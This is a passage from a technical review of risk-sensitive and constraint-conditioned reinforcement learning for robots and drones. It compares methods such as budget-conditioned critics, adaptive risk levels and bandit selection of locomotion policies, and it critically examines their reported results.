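Here Q is the predicted return or cost, ψ is a list of features of the state and action, and z is a list of weights that depends only on the limit L. If z changes smoothly with L, the critic can estimate values for L = 30 from what it learned at 20 and 40.

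In the second part, the algorithm calculates for each limit how likely each action should be. It multiplies the current policy's probability of the action by

exp[(Q for return − λ × Q for cost)/η].

Solving a small optimisation problem gives λ and η for each limit. A stricter limit generally needs a larger λ, which makes costly actions less likely. The policy network then learns to imitate the resulting action probabilities at many limits, including ones for which the agent never collected data.

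Yao and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first adds the limit to the observations of a standard algorithm. The second trains a separate policy for each of the three limits and blends the actions of the two policies whose limits are closest to the requested one. The table shows each method's average cost above the limit, at limits for which the agents had collected no data.

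| Task | Method of Yao and colleagues | Limit added to observations | Blend of separate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circling | 0.83 | 6.29 | 5.59 |
| Car, circling | 1.49 | 12.74 | 9.14 |
| Drone, circling | 0.47 | 14.97 | 7.23 |
| Drone, running | 0.33 | 9.96 | 60.39 |
| Ant, running | 3.25 | 7.76 | 0.03 |

The full method exceeded its limits by less than the other methods did on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, the blended policies almost never exceeded theirs, though they earned about 8% less reward. Replacing the special critic raised the average excess for the circling drone from 0.47 to 7.74, so the critic accounts for much of the improvement.

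A further test used six separately trained policies instead of three. Their average excess fell from 16.72 to 12.49, compared with 0.69 for the new method. But this comparison leaves out the ant, the only robot for which the separate policies did better. The running drone's results also largely determine the averages.

These results are weak evidence against simply adding the limit to the observations, because that method failed after training on only three limits. Huang and colleagues also gave the limit to their policy network as a plain input, but they drew it from a continuous range, and their policy stayed below it. Yao and colleagues used only a few limits because they consider it inefficient to collect data at many. However, a single policy can be trained with a new limit in every episode without needing more episodes, as Choi and colleagues did with α. A continuous range is still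 harder for standard constrained methods, because they adjust a penalty weight to suit one limit.

The averages also don't show at which limits the excess occurs. An excess of 3.25 matters little at a limit of 60, but it is about a third of a limit of 10. Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the excess at limits that the agent did not use for data collection. They assume that the critic's formula is correct and that z is close to a polynomial in L. The bound also contains constants that nobody knows for a real network, so an operator could not use it to calculate how far a particular robot might exceed its limit.

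Even if a policy meets its limit on average, its cost can vary widely. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains budget-conditioned policies from fixed datasets, reports a policy with a mean cost of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 2.10 on one task. Since costs cannot be negative, some results must have been several times higher than the mean.

### A whole family of risk measures as the input

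Some users have the opposite problem: they know which risk measure they want, but the policy accepts only one kind. A bank might have to use CVaR for one decision and the median for another. Choi and colleagues trained separate networks for CVaR and for the power-law measure. Yoo and colleagues trained one agent for a whole family called weighted value-at-risk,

WVaR of Z = ∫₀¹ q(τ) φ(τ) dτ,

where q(τ) is the τ-quantile of the return and the weights φ(τ) add up to 1. CVaR at level α gives every quantile below α a weight of 1/α and the rest a weight of zero. The median puts all the weight at τ = 0.5, and the Wang measure spreads it smoothly. A user could also combine measures. For delivery route A, which returned −20 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, half the weight on CVaR at α = 0.1 and half on the median gives 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5.

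The agent needs a compact description of such a measure to use it as an input. Yoo and colleagues start from a rising curve that turns uniform random fractions into the fractions at which the critic should predict quantiles. For CVaR, the curve multiplies each fraction by α. An encoder network reduces points on the curve to a short list of numbers, plus one number for the measure's optimism. This last number is the curve's average height, which is 0.5 for a neutral measure and α/2 for CVaR. A decoder network turns these numbers back into a curve.

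The researchers first train the encoder and decoder on random curves. Then, for each update of the agent, they decode random numbers into a new risk measure. They cap the optimism value because very optimistic measures can make training unstable. They also built the decoder so that its curves can only rise, because curves that fall would distort the weights. Without this restriction, the agent in a one-step test problem chose nearly correct actions only for the neutral measure.

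Yoo and colleagues trained a general agent without specifying the risk measures used in the tests, which included CVaR, Wang and a measure that distorts probabilities as people tend to. They compared it with agents trained separately for each measure. In a simulated market with low volatility, the general agent scored 3.9% to 54% higher. In a volatile market, its scores ranged from 6.8% lower to 47% higher, excluding one measure on which the separately trained agent's score was an outlier. In a driving simulator, the general agent scored 16% to 54% higher.

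The tested measures all belong to the same family as the random curves, so these results do not show that the agent can handle measures outside that family, such as variance. The method also does not help an operator who has no risk measure in mind, since it offers even more settings to choose from.

### Learning other objectives from one set of data

An operator can also express caution through the reward, for example by raising the penalty for effort or collisions. For ANYmal, Schneider and colleagues found that reward weights worked less well than a risk parameter. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) introduces a more efficient way to train a policy on many rewards. The agent collects all its data while pursuing one nominal reward, but stores the parts of that reward separately. At each update, the algorithm draws new weights for about half of the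 stored experiences and recalculates their rewards. In one version, it multiplies each nominal weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 and gives these factors to the policy and critic as inputs.

This resembles redrawing α for the indoor robot, except that that robot also collected data at many risk levels. Nauman and colleagues found that changing only the input changed a simulated runner's speed, a hopper's height and a walking humanoid's effort. The results were comparable to those of an agent that had collected data for every reward. In a harder test, they switched a humanoid between eight different tasks. For the best pairs of tasks, it reached up to 40% of optimal performance without more training and up to 90% after another 250,000 steps. Other pairs gave little benefit.

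Nauman and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may not learn behaviour that is rare in data collected under the nominal reward, which could be a serious weakness when the new objective is caution. In the corridor experiment of Carrara and colleagues, an agent that explored only for reward hardly entered the safe corridor, and the policy trained on its data did badly at low budgets. A cautious nominal reward might have the opposite problem, leaving too little data on bold behaviour. More importantly for an operator, doubling the collision penalty does not correspond to any particular collision rate.

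### Reusing fixed policies without training

The method that Chehade, Bedi and colleagues present in *TRAM* goes further and changes no network parameters after the operator specifies the risk. It starts with a library of policies trained without regard to risk, each for a different task. In use, it scores every available action a in state s under each policy j as

score = Qⱼ(s, a) − c × ρⱼ,

where Qⱼ is the return expected on the new task if policy j takes over after the action, ρⱼ is the policy's risk, and c sets the caution. The agent takes the action with the highest score, so it can switch policies at every step. The risk can be any function of where a policy spends its time, such as a penalty that grows with the time spent in a danger zone.

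For example, suppose one policy offers a return of 10 with a risk of 3, and another offers 8 with a risk of 0.5. At c = 0 the agent follows the first. At c = 1 the scores (return minus c times risk) are 7 and 7.5, so it follows the second. An operator can mark a new danger zone on the map, recalculate each policy's risk, and use the new scores immediately.

Chehade and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-joint arm, with a danger zone added after training. The failure rate fell from 85% to 26%. For a simulated robot that had to reach a goal near a circular barrier, the probability of hitting the barrier fell from 50.2% to 20.9% over 1,000 episodes. These are large improvements without retraining, but few operators would accept a robot that fails on a fifth or a quarter of its runs.

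The score cannot guarantee a limit on the risk of the combined behaviour. Each ρⱼ is the risk of following one policy throughout, but an agent that switches between policies can reach states that none of them would reach alone. The value of ρⱼ also does not depend on the current state, so a policy that usually crosses the danger zone has its score reduced by the same amount at the edge of the zone as far from it, where its next action may be harmless. Operators can exclude policies whose own risk exceeds a threshold, but this does not limit the combined risk either.

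The library may also lack a suitable policy. Chehade and colleagues argue for training without regard to risk because cautious training might remove bold behaviour that a later task needs. That is reasonable when the later risk is unknown, but if every stored policy goes through the danger zone, the method may have no good detour to choose. A policy trained over a range of limits has at least learned to act cautiously, though only around hazards present in training.

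### Checking the setting against observed failures

An operator can check a failure limit by counting failures. If a robot completes 29 independent runs without a collision, its collision rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, the operator needs 299 runs without a collision, and more if there are any collisions. Very strict limits therefore take a lot of testing, and no amount of testing can reliably show that a policy meets the limit if its true collision rate is exactly at the limit. Still, the operator knows before the test which results would count against the policy.

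A tail fraction is harder to audit. Setting α = 0.1 does not imply any particular number of collisions, so the operator cannot check it by counting collisions. The operator could instead compare the policy's average over its worst tenth of runs with that of other policies, but this requires having other policies and uses only ten of every hundred runs from each. The result may also reveal little about failures. In the driving simulator of Yoo and colleagues, two agents had similar scores on the same risk measure but very different collision rates.

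However, an operator can choose α to meet a failure limit by measuring the failure rate at several levels. For example, the indoor robot with the sparse sensor averaged 0.29 collisions per episode at α = 0.5, so an operator willing to accept 0.3 could use that setting. These measurements would hold only in similar surroundings. A policy that takes a failure limit as input also needs testing in new surroundings, as shown by the car that entered the oncoming lane with a budget of zero. But with such a policy, the operator can start by testing the requested limit instead of measuring the whole range.

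Counting failures also ignores how serious they are. A limit on the collision rate counts a scratch and a wreck equally, whereas a low α gives extra weight to the worst outcomes if the reward reflects the damage. The safety critic of Yang, Simão and colleagues combines a limit with this extra weight by limiting the CVaR of harm. An operator can check measured damage against that limit, but needs enough runs to observe the rare, serious accidents that determine the CVaR.

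## Agents that set their own risk level from their uncertainty

An operator who can set a robot's caution still has to decide when to change it. A small drone can pass from open space into a narrow gap within a second, which leaves a person little time to react. Several research groups have therefore built agents that calculate their own risk level, α, from a measure of their uncertainty.

Uncertainty from chance comes from randomness in the environment or things the sensors cannot detect, and it remains however long the agent trains. Uncertainty from lack of experience means the agent has met too few similar situations, so more training data reduces it. The drone navigator Adaptive Risk-Tendency responds to uncertainty from chance, while Automatic Risk Adaptation and DRL-ORA respond to uncertainty from lack of experience.

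### Caution in unfamiliar states

Automatic Risk Adaptation (ARA), the method of Schubert and colleagues, measures how new a state is to the agent. A target network with random weights turns each state into a list of numbers and never changes. A predictor network learns to reproduce those numbers for the states that the agent visits. The squared difference between the two outputs, u, is small for familiar states and large for unfamiliar ones. The algorithm divides u by its running average and at every step sets

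α = e^(−u).

A state with no error has α = 1, one with average error has α = 0.37, and one with three times the average error has α = 0.05. The reasoning is that an agent penalised for failing learns to avoid failures, so the states around them should be rare in its experience.

ARA does not produce a risk-conditioned policy. In the walking experiments, the policy does not receive α as an input, and α affects only the updates of the policy network, where it sets how cautiously the policy learns to act in each state. Once the weights are fixed, a high novelty reading cannot make the robot more careful. Schubert and colleagues tested their agents at intervals during training, so their results mostly concern caution while learning.

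They report up to seven times fewer failures than fixed-level CVaR policies in BipedalWalkerHardcore, where a simulated two-legged robot walks over varied obstacles and a fall counts as a failure. They trained fixed-level agents at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 but do not state which one the factor of seven refers to. They also report four times fewer failures than the risk-neutral agent. The fixed-level agent in the comparison therefore fell almost twice as often as the risk-neutral one, which makes it a weak baseline.

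ARA's robot fell less often than all the others throughout training, but the agents with α fixed at 0.5 and 0.75 earned more reward. The reward grows with the distance walked, up to 300, and a fall subtracts 100. Since ARA's robot fell less and still earned less than those two agents, it must have walked less far, so some of its safety probably came from stopping or slowing down in front of obstacles.

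In two other tasks, the researchers randomly changed the robot's mass and friction by up to 20% in every episode. On a four-legged "ant", ARA's final reward was at least 14% higher than any other agent's. On a one-legged hopper, ARA only matched the agent with α fixed at 0.75. An agent with that same fixed level earned about 60% of ARA's reward on the ant, so a user who had to choose one level for both robots would have done better with ARA. On an easier two-legged walker, ARA earned 23% more than an agent with α fixed at 0.25 but less than the risk-neutral agent.

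The researchers' first argument for adapting α is weaker than it appears. They calculated a policy for a small grid with lava and a light wind, then tested it in other winds at levels of α in steps of 0.1. The best level was 0.5 in one wind, 0.1 in another and 0.9 in a third, which they take as evidence that no fixed level suits every condition. But they ran only 100 episodes per level, so chance could explain these differences. In the third wind, the failure rate averaged 44% across levels and ranged from 34% to 49%. Ten policies that all had a true failure rate of 44% would typically differ by about 15 percentage points between best and worst through chance alone. In the other winds, the range was smaller than chance would typically produce.

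ARA also requires choosing a formula for α in place of α itself. When Schubert and colleagues tried α = 1 − u and α = 1 − u² on the ant with changing mass and friction, it hardly improved after the first 200,000 steps. They attribute the success of e^(−u) to its sensitivity to small errors. But the linear formula may have failed because it was too cautious. Since 1 − u is never larger than e^(−u), the linear formula is at least as cautious for every error, and it reaches zero at u = 1, where the error is only average.

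### Caution when predicted returns vary

*Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) trained a 27.5-gram drone to fly through clutter it had not seen before. Its four lasers point forward, back, left and right, and measure distances up to 4 m. They cannot detect an obstacle between two beams, so the same four readings can precede a clear flight or a crash. A distributional critic can represent this uncertainty by predicting a wide spread of returns.

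The drone's signal is the spread of the worse half of those predictions,

V = (2/N) × Σ (qᵢ − median)²,

where N is the number of predicted quantiles and the sum runs over the lower half of them. For delivery route A, which returned −20 one time in ten and 10 otherwise, the median is 10. One fifth of the lower half lies 30 below it, so V = 0.2 × 900 = 180. Route B always returned 5, so its V is 0.

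The algorithm keeps two weights, w₁ and w₂. Every 0.1 seconds, it multiplies the change in V by a step size of 0.5, subtracts the result from w₁ and adds it to w₂. The risk level is

α = 0.1 + 0.9 × exp(w₁)/[exp(w₁) + exp(w₂)].

A rise in V therefore lowers α, which always stays between 0.1 and 1. Liu and colleagues describe this as forecasting the uncertainty. However, when the algorithm adds up successive changes in V, all the intermediate values cancel, which leaves

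α = 0.1 + 0.9/[1 + exp(V − V₀ − d)],

where V₀ is the starting value of V and d is the starting difference w₁ − w₂. With d = 3, α begins at 0.96, falls to 0.55 when V has risen by 3, and falls to 0.14 when V has risen by 6. The level depends only on the latest V and the starting values, so the rule neither forecasts nor remembers anything. It also measures V relative to its starting value. If that is the value at take-off, a drone launched among obstacles would treat their danger as normal.

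The researchers drew α between 0 and 1 for each training episode, so training covered the full range of risk levels. But they kept α constant within an episode and did not give it to the critic as an input, so the critic's predictions cannot reflect how later flying depends on α.

Liu and colleagues compared the adaptive drone with five fixed risk levels in simulation, using 100 random environments at each of three obstacle densities. With 12 obstacles, the adaptive drone reached the goal in 70% of flights and collided in 15%. No fixed level did better on either measure, but the closest were α = 0.25, with 67% successes, and α = 0.1, with 17% collisions, and chance could explain either difference. The adaptive drone's advantage was doing about as well as the best fixed level on both measures together. It took 11.8 seconds per successful flight, compared with 18.5 at α = 0.1 and 8.1 at α =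 1. With only two obstacles, adapting α made no clear difference.

The real drone flew 15 times with each of three agents. The adaptive agent and the agent with α fixed at 0.1 completed every flight without a collision, while the risk-neutral agent crashed five times. The adaptive drone was 15% to 20% faster than the one with α fixed at 0.1, depending on the room. These flights show that adapting α can be better than constant strong caution. The researchers did not test it on the real drone against constant moderate caution (α = 0.25 or 0.5), which was also faster than α = 0.1 in simulation.

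### Caution where estimates keep changing

*DRL-ORA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures lack of experience with an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn the same task. The networks tend to agree about actions with plenty of data and disagree about the rest. The agent treats the networks' value estimates for each action as a distribution and ranks actions by the CVaR of this distribution. It is cautious only about the networks' disagreement and remains risk-neutral towards chance in the environment.

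The algorithm keeps a separate α, between 0.1 and 1, for each combination of state and action, and it can change these levels after every step of training. It picks the α that minimises

Σ |CVaR of Xᵢ − CVaR of Xᵢ₊₁| − σα,

where Xᵢ is the distribution of estimates at step i and σ is a positive random number. Both CVaRs are at level α. Apart from the random term, the rule selects the level at which the estimate has changed least so far.

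The risk level with the most stable value estimate is not always the safest. Suppose that nine of ten networks value an action at 10 and the last values it at −10. If the pessimistic network then changes its estimate to 0, the mean rises only from 8 to 9, but the CVaR at α = 0.1 rises from −10 to 0, so the rule favours α = 1, the less cautious setting. If instead the nine optimistic networks drop to 5 and the pessimistic one stays at −10, the mean falls by 4.5 and the CVaR at α = 0.1 does not change, so the rule favours α = 0.1. The agent gives little weight to its most pessimistic network when that network's estimate is changing, which is when a designer might most want the agent to be careful.

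At the start of training there are no changes to add up, and −σα is lowest at α = 1, so the agent begins boldly, whereas ARA begins cautiously because everything is new. Wu and colleagues report that α did start high and later fell in two of their tasks, drone navigation and packing a knapsack. But in their first experiment, on balancing a pole, a schedule that started cautiously, raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 and then lowering it again, beat the fixed levels.

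The knapsack task is the cleanest test of the adaptation because it is deterministic. The same ensemble with α fixed at 1 learned more slowly in the early episodes, so the changing level did help there. An agent without an ensemble also did much better at α = 1 than at α = 0.1, as one would expect in such a task.

### The drone task in three studies

Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who did not design Adaptive Risk-Tendency, both reran the simulated drone task. Their results allow a comparison between Adaptive Risk-Tendency and fixed risk levels. Both groups were testing their own methods, so they had a reason to want Adaptive Risk-Tendency to do poorly, but no reason to favor fixed levels over it. The figures are percentages of flights, and the remaining flights ran out of time.

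| Study | Agent | Reached goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 12 obstacles | Fixed, α = 0.25 | 67 | 25 |
| | Fixed, α = 1 | 57 | 41 |
| | Adaptive Risk-Tendency | 70 | 15 |
| Wu and colleagues, 12 obstacles | Fixed, α = 0.5 | 48 | 32 |
| | Fixed, α = 1 | 52 | 25 |
| | Adaptive Risk-Tendency | 54 | 25 |
| | DRL-ORA | 64 | 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues, up to 11 obstacles | Fixed, α = 0.5 | 70 | 6 |
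| | Adaptive Risk-Tendency | 69 | 6 |

In both reruns, a good fixed level did about as well as Adaptive Risk-Tendency. In Wu and colleagues' results at lower densities, with two and six obstacles, the agent with α fixed at 1 had slightly more successes and fewer collisions than the adaptive agent. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a survey of tiny drones, still credits the adaptive method with higher success rates than fixed policies. Zhang and colleagues appear to have picked the best fixed level from their results, which slightly favours the fixed level. Adaptation saves an operator from having to find that level by testing, which is a fair argument for it even when the results are equal.

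DRL-ORA succeeded most often of these agents in Wu and colleagues' tests because fewer of its flights ran out of time. With 12 obstacles, it ran out of time in 8% of flights, compared with 23% for the agent with α fixed at 1. That agent collided less often than DRL-ORA at all three obstacle densities, by two or three percentage points. Another adaptive method, which selects its risk level by the reward it collects, also collided less often than DRL-ORA at every density.

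Zhang and colleagues also tried the drone's rule on a simulated boat that cannot sense the currents around it. In the hardest setting, the boat reached its goal in 65% of trials with the rule and 73% with α fixed at 1. In all three settings, its average reward was lower with the rule than with α fixed at 1. They had trained the boat's critic only for risk-neutral behaviour, so the poor result could come from the signal or from using risk levels that the training had not covered.

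Their drone results suggest that the critic's training matters more than the adaptive rule. They trained a second critic with randomly varied weights on the predicted quantiles, so that each episode included many attitudes to risk. With this critic, the success rate was 84% both under the adaptive rule and at α = 1. The new training raised the success rate by about 15 points, while switching between a good fixed level and the adaptive rule changed it by two points at most.

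### New but harmless, familiar but dangerous

If someone repainted an office or put down a new carpet and the robot's cameras picked up the difference, ARA's novelty error would rise and α would fall, even though the office was no more dangerous than before. During training, this can perpetuate itself because a cautious agent keeps away from the new area, so the area stays unfamiliar. Schubert and colleagues saw something similar with the ant when its mass and friction did not change. The runs that did badly had lower values of α and explored less.

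An ensemble might also disagree about the carpet, but DRL-ORA would not necessarily become cautious, because its rule responds to changes in the estimates. The effect on the drone's signal is hard to predict, because the critic learned its predictions from other surroundings and nothing in its training determines how widely they should spread in these.

In the opposite case, a robot has gone through a narrow gap thousands of times but still crashes on one attempt in ten. ARA's predictor network has been trained on the gap many times, so u is close to zero and α is close to 1. If the gap has the returns of delivery route A and a detour has those of route B, the agent compares their means, 7 and 5, and takes the gap. DRL-ORA would also take it, since its networks give similar estimates of the average return and it is neutral towards chance. This may be acceptable to a designer who wants protection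 only from the agent's ignorance, but reducing crashes requires a signal that responds to known danger.

Adaptive Risk-Tendency has such a signal, but it arrives one step late. The drone chooses an action at the current α, calculates V for that action and then adjusts α for the next step. If it starts towards the gap at α close to 1, V is 180 and α falls to about 0.1. On the next step it turns towards the detour, V drops to 0, α returns to its starting value and the drone may turn back towards the gap. A step lasts a tenth of a second, so the delay is harmless if the gap is still some way off. But the drone could keep switching between the two routes until it has to commit to one, and its route would then depend on α at that moment.

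V also measures how uncertain the return is, not how bad it is. If every predicted return is −25 (the penalty for a collision), V is zero and the rule raises α. Even an accurate signal depends on the critic's predictions. In Prasad's tests on Atari games, many of the strongest differences in risk that critics predicted were false.

A direct measure of danger avoids some of these problems. *Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* describes a boat that adjusts its sensitivity to risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, the adjustment depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle. Under this rule, a new carpet would not affect an agent's caution, and a familiar obstacle would still make it cautious. But the agent cannot respond to hazards that its sensors miss, such as currents, and it would slow down beside a harmless wall. When Zhang and colleagues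 used the distance rule on the drone, 63% of flights succeeded, compared with 70% at α = 0.5.

Changing α also helps only if the agent has learned a better behavior at another risk level. Liu and colleagues placed their drone in front of a U-shaped obstacle, and every agent they tried, fixed or adaptive, got stuck in the corner. They suspect that such shapes were rare in training, in which case no value of α would have gotten the drone out.

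### A corrupted signal

A faulty sensor can mislead an ordinary policy about where the obstacles are, and in an agent that adjusts its own risk level, it can also change how cautious the agent is. Random noise makes observations look unfamiliar, which would raise a novelty error and lower α. The robot might then stop or stay still, so an attacker could disable it without causing a crash. A more dangerous attack would make an unfamiliar or risky scene resemble a familiar, safe one. The agent would then raise α and act less cautiously while misperceiving its surroundings.

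An attacker would need to alter the drone's laser readings so that the critic's lower predictions moved closer together. The drone's rule has no memory, so α would return to normal once the readings did, but a single risky action near an obstacle may be enough to cause a crash.

None of these studies tested what happens when someone alters the signals an agent relies on. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the simulated lasers, with a constant standard deviation of about 1 cm, to prepare the drone for real sensors. They use "adversarial environment" to mean the U-shaped obstacle. Schubert and colleagues changed the robot's body and the friction of its feet, but not its sensors. The hidden currents in Zhang and colleagues' boat task show that a signal can miss a hazard, but nobody had altered that signal.

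Homola, Li and van Kampen (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, included sensor noise in their tests of a simulated Cessna jet. During training, their cautious agent subtracts the standard deviation of the predicted return from its mean. The weight on the standard deviation shrinks to zero over the first 125 episodes, so by the time of the noise test the agent no longer had a risk signal for the noise to corrupt. The method seems useful for learning safely, since the cautious agent stopped crashing after about 25 episodes, while one that sought out uncertainty needed about 125.

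A test should first corrupt only the signal, leaving the policy's own observations intact, then corrupt both, and record α as well as collisions. It should include an agent with a fixed risk level under the same noise, to separate harm caused by changes in α from harm caused by bad observations. To limit the damage in advance, an operator could cap α, just as Adaptive Risk-Tendency already stops it from falling below 0.1. A corrupted signal could then make the agent too cautious, but not bolder than the operator allowed.

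## Choosing online among several trained policies

A robot can also find a suitable level of caution by trying several levels and comparing the results. This avoids relying on a measure of uncertainty, which may be low even when the robot faces a familiar danger. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained separate policies for the Unitree Go2 at different risk levels. While the robot walked, a program switched between the policies according to the reward each had earned so far.

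### Training under a CVaR constraint

Instead of maximising CVaR itself, Zeng and Dixit maximised the mean return with a floor F under the CVaR:

maximise E[Z] subject to CVaR of Z ≥ F,

where Z is the return. The algorithm turns the constraint into a penalty with a weight λ, which rises while CVaR is below the floor and falls while it is above. Each point by which a return falls short of a threshold η then costs an extra λ/α points. With η = 10, α = 0.25 and λ = 0.5, for example, an episode that returns 4 counts as 4 − 2 × 6 = −8, while an episode that returns 15 still counts as 15. The researchers chose this form because methods that maximise only CVaR give little weight to good episodes and so learn less from success.

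During training, each new floor F is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the current α-quantile of the return. This quantile is never below CVaR, so once the policy stops improving, the floor will usually be above CVaR and λ will rise to its cap. From then on, training in effect maximises the mean plus a fixed multiple of CVaR. An operator therefore can't treat F as a guaranteed minimum.

The researchers trained policies at five risk levels and an ordinary policy with PPO. Each policy took about 15 minutes to train on one workstation, with 2,048 simulated robots walking on flat ground. The researchers then exposed all the policies to eight disturbances that were not part of training.

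| Disturbance in simulation | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Drifting error in the velocity readings | Low α |
| Joint commands delayed by 0.05 s | Low α |
| Rough ground with height differences up to 10 cm | Low α |
| Random pushes every 5 s | Low α |
| Changed friction | α = 0.25 |
| Old observations replacing current ones 60% of the time | α = 0.25 |
| Joint gains varied far beyond the training range | Ordinary |
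| A 20-degree slope | Ordinary |

These results come from ten training runs per level, with 1,000 simulated robots per run, so they are more reliable than those of most studies described so far. The paper's abstract claims nearly twice the mean and tail performance of other methods in unseen environments. The detailed results support this for α = 0.05 when compared with the ordinary policy under the first two disturbances.

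Zeng and Dixit attribute the ordinary policy's two wins to those conditions being the closest to training. That is hard to accept for a 20-degree slope, since all the policies had trained on flat ground. If even the designers cannot easily predict which policy suits which condition, that is a good reason to let the robot choose by trial.

### The upper-confidence rule

Choosing among options with unknown average rewards is known as a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Always using the policy with the best average so far would be a mistake, because a good policy that was unlucky on its first trial might never get another. An upper-confidence rule therefore adds a bonus for uncertainty. For each policy it calculates

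score = m + √(2vL/N) + 3RL/N,

where m and v are the mean and variance of the policy's returns so far, N is the number of trials it has had, and R is the range of possible returns. L is a logarithmic term that grows slowly as trials accumulate. The policy with the highest score runs next.

Suppose policy A has averaged 10 over 100 trials and policy B has averaged 9 over 20, with v = 4, R = 10 and L = 5 for both. Their scores are 12.1 and 17.9, so the robot tries B again. If B still averages 9 after 100 trials, its score is 11.1 and the robot goes back to A.

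The usual measure of a rule for choosing among policies is regret, the reward lost by not using the best policy from the start. Regret stops growing if the rule settles on the best policy.

### The ramp and the hidden cones

On the real robot, the bandit chose among α = 0.05, α = 0.25 and the ordinary policy. The robot walked on flat ground, over a ramp, and on turf with soft 11 cm football cones hidden underneath. A run on the turf succeeded if the robot stayed on its feet and followed commands for 80 seconds. The last column shows how often the bandit chose each policy after 5,000 control steps, or just under two minutes, across seven trials on each surface.

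| Surface and policy | Successful runs (%) | Reward per second | Chosen at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, α = 0.05 | 100 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Flat, α = 0.25 | 100 | 1.31 | 0 |
| Flat, ordinary | 100 | 1.35 | 100 |
| Ramp, α = 0.05 | 55 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Ramp, α = 0.25 | 70 | 1.32 | 100 |
| Ramp, ordinary | 30 | 1.18 | 0 |
| Grass, α = 0.05 | 85 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Grass, α = 0.25 | 60 | 1.14 | 53 |
| Grass, ordinary | 55 | 1.09 | 47 |

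Zeng and Dixit report 15 experiments per policy and surface, but 15 runs cannot produce success rates of 30, 55, 70 or 85%, and rounding to the nearest 5% explains only some of them. Every figure would fit 20 runs. With 20 runs, only the difference between 70% and 30% on the ramp would be hard to attribute to chance.

On flat ground and the ramp, the bandit settled on the policy with the highest reward. On grass, it discarded α = 0.05, the policy that stayed upright most often, because the bandit maximises reward and that policy earned the least. It split its choices between two policies that failed in 40% and 45% of their runs. The paper's text and table differ on which policy earned the most per second on grass (the ordinary policy in the text, α = 0.25 in the table), but both rank α = 0.05 last. The researchers acknowledge that the bandit does not favour safer policies with lower reward.

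The reward mainly measures how well the robot follows its velocity command, with no separate penalty for falling. Even so, α = 0.05 might have scored best if the bandit had compared whole runs. Multiplying each policy's average time on its feet by its average reward per second gives about 78 points for α = 0.05, 70 for the ordinary policy and 67 for α = 0.25. The bandit compared much shorter stretches. Zeng and Dixit give the episode length as 10, which would be a fifth of a second if they mean control steps. A fall then lowers the return of only a few stretches, and the rule does not count the reward that the robot could have earned later had it stayed up. A designer who wants a bandit to avoid falls could lengthen the stretches or add a penalty for falling.

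The cautious policy succeeded on grass, but some of its stability may have come from standing still. When the researchers commanded a faster walk of 1 m/s, the robot at α = 0.05 stopped advancing once a foot caught in a cone.

Trying policies on a real robot can also damage it and take time. On the ramp, the bandit initially chose the ordinary policy 54% of the time (measured after 25 seconds), though this policy succeeded in only 30% of its own runs. The regret calculation includes the reward lost in such trials but not the damage to the robot or the time spent setting it back on its feet.

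The rule also assumes that each policy's average return stays the same. A robot that walks from a floor onto a ramp starts with averages from the floor, and these favour the ordinary policy, which did worst on the ramp. Zeng and Dixit suggest using only recent returns, which would require choosing how far back to look.

The paper does not compare the bandit with a fixed α of 0.25. According to its table, that policy earned the most on the ramp and on grass, and 3% less than the best policy on flat ground. Once someone had found it, a good fixed setting would have done about as well as the bandit, as was also true for the drones that adapted their own risk level.

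### Safer targets and fewer falls

A bandit algorithm can rank policies by CVaR instead of the mean. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*, note that the regret bounds of earlier algorithms for this problem grow with 1/α². For the same difference in CVaR between two policies, the bound is therefore 25 times as large at α = 0.05 as at α = 0.25. The bound is larger at small α because fewer trials fall in the tail that the algorithm has to estimate.

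Before every choice, their own algorithm gives each option's past rewards new random weights, calculates the CVaR of the reweighted rewards and picks the option with the highest CVaR. This CVaR varies widely for an option with few trials, so the algorithm tries that option again from time to time. They prove that, if rewards are bounded, no consistently good algorithm can have lower regret in the long run. The algorithm did better than upper-confidence rules at choosing maize planting dates in a crop simulator. A robot using it would still have to try its bad policies to identify them.

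Another possible target is the policy with the highest mean among those that meet a risk limit. In *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits*, Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) call an option a "deceiver arm" if it has a better average than the right choice but exceeds the risk limit. If the Go2 were allowed to fail in at most one run in five on grass, the α = 0.25 policy and the ordinary policy would both be deceivers. However, Kagrecha and colleagues' algorithm treats an option as acceptable until there is evidence against it, and for a robot that evidence would be falls.

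*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) starts with a finite family of policies and allows only those whose estimated risk, plus a safety margin, is below the limit. The margin covers the largest likely underestimate of risk across the whole family, because a search through many candidates tends to turn up one whose risk looks low by luck. If no candidate qualifies, the agent falls back on a policy already known to be safe. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses data from a safe policy to set how far an untested one may depart from it.

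These methods have not solved the Go2's problem. Guo and colleagues tested theirs on tasks such as question answering and medical claims, and their guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows. The guarantee also requires a safe fallback, but on grass the Go2 failed in 15% of runs even at α = 0.05. If at most one run in twenty may fail, the only acceptable fallback might be to keep the robot from walking on grass.

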